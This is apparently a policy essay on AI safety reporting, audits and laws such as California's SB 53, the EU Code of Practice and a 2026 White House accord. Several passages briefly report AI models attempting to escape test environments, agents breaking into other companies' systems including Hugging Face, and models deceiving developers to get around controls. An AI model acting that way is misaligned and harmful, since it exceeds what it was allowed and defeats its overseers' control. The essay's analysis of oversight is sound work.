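The biggest difference between AI and these industries is that the worst AI harms are rare or have never happened. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and reporting halves it to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 2,300 developer-years of data from developers that report and as many from developers that don't. With ten developers in each group, that would take about 230 years.

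Even ordinary food poisoning was too rare for researchers in the Los Angeles studies to reliably detect a 20% change in hospital admissions. The county averaged 213 admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s. King and Lenox measured chemical companies' routine emissions rather than their accidents, because there were too few accidents to be informative.

AI researchers can likewise count smaller events, such as successful jailbreaks or attempts by a model to escape a test environment, but they know much less about how these relate to a disaster. Microbiologists understand why food left warm makes people ill, so a hygiene inspector has good grounds for deducting points for it. But nobody has been able to check whether developers with better scores on a biological weapons test are less likely to contribute to an attack.

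Deliberate misuse creates another problem. If nine out of ten restaurants become cleaner, far fewer people will get ill. But suppose ten AI models each give dangerous help in 10% of attempts, and nine of the developers cut this to 1%. The average falls to 1.9%, which would count as a large improvement in most studies of disclosure. An attacker who can use any of the models will choose the tenth, which still gives dangerous help in 10% of attempts. For this kind of risk, the behaviour of the least careful developer therefore matters more than the average improvement, and that developer may be the one that doesn't report.

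AI products also change much faster than restaurant kitchens. A kitchen changes little from year to year, so researchers can compare it before and after a new rule. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in a year, so any change in the failure rate could come from the new model rather than from the reporting.

These problems are smaller for common harms, such as false medical or voting information, which researchers could study much as they studied restaurants. A lottery could decide when each developer starts publishing an independently measured error rate, and those still waiting would serve as a comparison group. Researchers would need data from several earlier years, or at least several earlier models, to avoid mistaking an existing trend for an effect of publication. They would also need to count both the people a chatbot answered and those it turned away.

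## What audits and legal duties add

In other industries, disclosure tended to work best when someone outside the company did the measuring or could penalise a bad result. AI reporting is starting to get some of both. Six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors, who can check whether a company's report is accurate and complete. Laws can make an unwilling company report, and those in California and the EU now give legal force to part of what developers report.

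| Arrangement | Example | Who checks | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The 2023 White House pledges | Outsiders, using public evidence | Criticism |
| Pledge with an auditor | The White House accord of September 2026 | An auditor the company hires | A critical report to the board |
| Signed code | The EU Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Possible fines under the law behind the code |
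| Statute | California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Civil penalties |

The table is ordered from least to most legally binding, but the penalties don't follow that order. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU code, yet the law behind it allows much larger fines than California's law does.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

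Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems without anyone intending it.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
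- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

One advantage of this design is that the directors can hear bad news from more than one source. If a manager who wants to launch on time plays down a test result, the internal team or the outside auditor can still report it to the board committee. This works less well if the directors depend on the chief executive for their seats. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board.

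The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan lists what each company then promised:

| Date | What should be done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The company has a safety team of its own, has appointed an outside auditor, and has announced a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | The controls meet minimum standards set inside the company, and independent directors have met to check that it is keeping to the accord |

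The directors' meeting is only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The order of the dates is also a little odd, because companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor might spend that month helping to write the standards and then have to judge its own work.

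### What the accord leaves open

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires, or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but the point is sound. Two companies could both hire an external auditor by 31 December, with one letting a team of specialists examine all its models for three months and the other paying a firm to confirm in a week that certain documents exist.

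The companies have not publicly agreed on what the audits must cover or when they must end, and they have not promised to publish the results. Under the accord, the auditor's reports go to the board committee, so an audit could find serious problems without customers, rivals or lawmakers hearing about them. The "minimum internal standards" might also differ from company to company.

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, though with questions still to answer.

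Enforcement is the other gap. The White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The task force that agreed the deadlines has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its officials can embarrass a company that misses a deadline but can't fine it for breaking the accord.

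Supporters can reply that the accord is only "a start", as Zuckerberg called it, and that its text allows for the possibility that lawmakers will later turn its measures into law. On paper, it also adds a commitment for at least one signatory. xAI had dropped a promise of outside tests of its safeguards from its 2025 framework, but it has now agreed to have an outsider assess its controls. Whether this changes much will depend on what the auditor is allowed to see.

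### What an audit can find out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) defines a serious audit as rigorous checking by a third party of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Many of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or promote such assessments, so they have some interest in its conclusions.

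They argue that published reports can't settle the matter, because readers rarely learn exactly how a test was run, whether its results apply more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Companies could publish more detail, but some of it would help attackers or competitors, and most readers couldn't interpret it. An auditor can examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion.

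| Question | What readers of a report can learn | What an auditor with access can do |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company leave out bad results? | Only what it chose to publish | Compare the report with the full record of tests |
| Did testers try hard to elicit dangerous abilities? | The company's description | Read the test logs and repeat some of the tests |
| Did anyone object to the release? | Usually nothing | Read records of the decision and interview staff |
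| Does the company protect models that only its staff use? | Usually little | Inspect the internal systems |

The first row matters most for shared reporting. An auditor can find unflattering results from tests that readers don't know about, which a common reporting format can't reveal.

Audits can also test claims about how often staff follow a procedure. Suppose a company reports that its safety team approves every major change to a model, when the team actually missed 5% of changes. An auditor who picks 60 changes at random from a long list and asks for the approvals has a good chance of finding at least one missing:

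1 − 0.95^60 = 0.95

This only works if the list is complete. If someone removes the unapproved changes first, the auditor will find none of them, however many records they check.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" partly to deal with this problem. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company gives them and examine the whole company rather than mainly a particular system. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level, roughly the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible. Readers therefore learn little from an "audited" label unless they know the level, and none of the six signatories has to reach a particular one.

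Outside evaluators' access has improved somewhat. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving them continuing, employee-like access, with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In October the testing group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring after an outside review, and OpenAI later said the monitoring had wider coverage.

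An evaluator who works inside the company can notice things that nobody thought to include in a contract. But outsiders who share an office with the staff for a year may become reluctant to criticise them. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

Audits also go out of date. Developers constantly change their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion could become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Areas that change slowly, such as governance, would get periodic reviews, and a new release or serious incident would trigger an extra one. A single audit without follow-up, which the accord seems to permit, would lose much of its value at the company's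 next release.

Even a thorough audit may not show whether a model is safe. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its test for biological weapons risk exactly as described, but the test may still be a poor guide to whether the model would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose some of the measures themselves instead of only checking the company's. That would help, but better tests still have to be developed.

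### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually pay their own auditors, who may worry that a harsh report will lose them the client. Financial auditing has long had this problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts from investors.

After Enron and similar scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and can punish the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The nonprofit could take away an auditor's accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards. They also want companies and auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to use standard contract terms that keep developers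 from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

Desai also warns that a developer can agree a narrow scope with its auditor, receive a favourable report on that part of its work, and let customers take it as approval of the whole system. Each audit report should therefore list what the auditor didn't examine. A bank choosing a model could then see, for example, that the auditor had checked the filters on the public chatbot but not the controls on agents.

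Strict standards would also have drawbacks. Few people understand both frontier models and auditing, and rushing to train more could produce many poor audits. Small developers may also struggle to pay for audits. Desai suggests matching the requirements to the risk, which seems sensible, although a small company can sometimes build a model nearly as capable as a large company's.

### The planned standards body

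Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could settle some of these questions because it would certify auditors as well as write standards. The Information most recently reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported in October that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may permit industry leaders to create a self-regulatory organisation. It is unclear whether this would be the same body.

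The companies subject to the standards would also run the organisation that writes them, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. They could choose tests that their models already pass, or set requirements that they can easily meet but that would seriously burden a small competitor. Having the organisation certify auditors makes the conflict worse, because an auditor who criticised a founding company might need that company's support to stay certified.

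The plan's model, FINRA, is also an industry body, but American law requires most brokerage firms to join it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules, and FINRA can fine or expel members. A regulator also backed the nuclear industry's institute. Without these powers, the AI body would look more like the chemical industry's early Responsible Care programme, whose members did no better than other companies.

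There is still a case for letting developers take part, because they know most about how their tests work and can update a standard faster than a legislature can. If the new body made every member run the same tests with the same settings, it could solve much of the comparability problem left by voluntary reports. Independent directors, published standards and a government veto would make the body easier to trust. The companies initially wanted federal oversight, so they may not be the main obstacle to it.

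### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that covers their assessments of catastrophic risk (roughly, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident), the results, and how far outsiders were involved.

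New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to apply from 1 January 2027. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 also builds on the California law.

The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but it is based on safety duties in the EU's AI Act that are legally binding. These duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. A company that doesn't sign the code must find another way to show that it complies. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

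| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Safety framework and similar information | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| Sent to officials | Regular summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents | Serious incidents | The full framework and model reports; serious incidents |
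| Usual time limit for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Common safety metric | No | No | No |

The EU regulator receives much more than the public does. A signatory can comply while publishing only a short summary, or nothing if a summary isn't needed to deal with the risk. This may be good for safety if officials read the reports and act on them, but it does little to help a customer compare two developers.

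California's law relies more on public documents, and it doesn't require an audit. An earlier version would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The EU code goes further by generally requiring signatories to let independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator.

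For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $1 million for one violation in California and $600 million in the EU. Suppose the company could avoid a delay costing $20 million by hiding a bad result, and had a 10% chance of getting caught. The expected fine would be at most $100,000 in California for a single violation and $60 million in the EU. Regulators may impose much less than the maximum, and the scandal could cost the company more than a Californian fine.

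### Still no common metric

The Californian, New York and EU rules all let companies choose their own tests and thresholds. One developer could comply by reporting a refusal rate from 300 prompts, and another by reporting the results of a laboratory trial with novices. The law would ensure that readers get both reports, but they might not be able to compare the results.

Lawmakers had some good reasons not to choose a metric. Models soon do so well on many tests that the scores stop being informative, and developers could train their models on whichever test the law named. It would be safer to require developers to report the conditions of each test, such as the number of attempts and whether filters were on, because these details stay relevant when the test changes.

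Developers also have to report to several regulators with different forms and deadlines. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney proposes one reporting standard that would fit SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. It covers the weeks when companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them. That period is one of the more useful places to start, because outsiders can't test a model that only the developer's staff can use.

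### The first year of compliance

The early evidence is mostly about documents. Meta published a fuller framework in April 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI updated their whistleblowing policies around the time California's law took effect. The leading American developers now usually publish a safety report when they release a major model, which they didn't always do in 2025. These changes closely match what the law requires, but they don't show how well the companies test their models.

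Mistral is harder to judge. It signed the EU code but had published no safety framework by June 2026. The code requires it to give its framework to the AI Office but to publish a summary only in some cases, so the lack of a published framework doesn't prove a violation.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to enforce a company's own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

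Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right, because the argument was about what OpenAI had meant. But under the law, the attorney general can now ask a court to penalise a company that departs from its framework. Before 2026, such a company risked only criticism.

Private lawsuits may add pressure. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' hack of Hugging Face, and Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely mainly on a computer fraud law. They also cite California's reporting law to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. Only the attorney general can seek the reporting law's own penalties, so the case does not directly test whether OpenAI met its reporting duties.

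Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These disclosures can't all be credited to SB 53, because its definition of a critical incident is narrow. Most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone could fall outside all of these categories.

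California's emergency services office receives the incident reports and must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. These should give a first idea of how many serious incidents companies report, though they probably won't show which companies had them.

### For and against compulsion

The best argument for a legal duty is that it reaches companies that wouldn't volunteer. When xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, the institute could do little except give it a lower grade, whereas a state can take a company to court. Reaching these companies matters most for dangers such as biological weapons, where an attacker will look for the least careful developer.

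But California's framework requirement covers only developers with revenue above $500 million, so a company with less revenue is exempt even if its model is powerful. State officials may also have trouble enforcing a penalty against a foreign developer that gives its model away online.

Legal duties also make lying riskier. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. If a company sells shares, investors can also sue it over misleading statements, which gives it more reason to describe risks plainly in a prospectus than in advertising. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and Duball also reports that the company acknowledged that errors or misalignment could cause real harm.

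The main argument against compulsion is that lawyers will write the reports, and a company has a reason to promise less if breaking a published promise is illegal. Suppose a framework contains ten precise commitments and the company has a 5% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. If these chances are independent, it has a 40% chance of breaking at least one (1 − 0.95^10), compared with about 10% if it makes only two commitments. A cautious lawyer would cut the other eight or replace "will" with "may". Other companies' lawyers have probably noticed that OpenAI's defence of its GPT-5.3-Codex release depended on the meaning of a few words.

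The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's framework became more precise about large-scale harm, using the same figures as SB 53. Google DeepMind removed a number from one of its thresholds in 2025, before the law applied, so companies can become vaguer without a law prompting them. SB 53 also discourages vagueness by requiring companies to justify material changes and by excusing false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

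Researchers could test whether the law makes reports better or worse by scoring the same companies' frameworks from before and after January 2026 on the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used. They would need to count precise commitments separately from general descriptions, because a longer document could contain fewer commitments. Developers the law doesn't cover could serve as a rough comparison group, though many have never published a framework.
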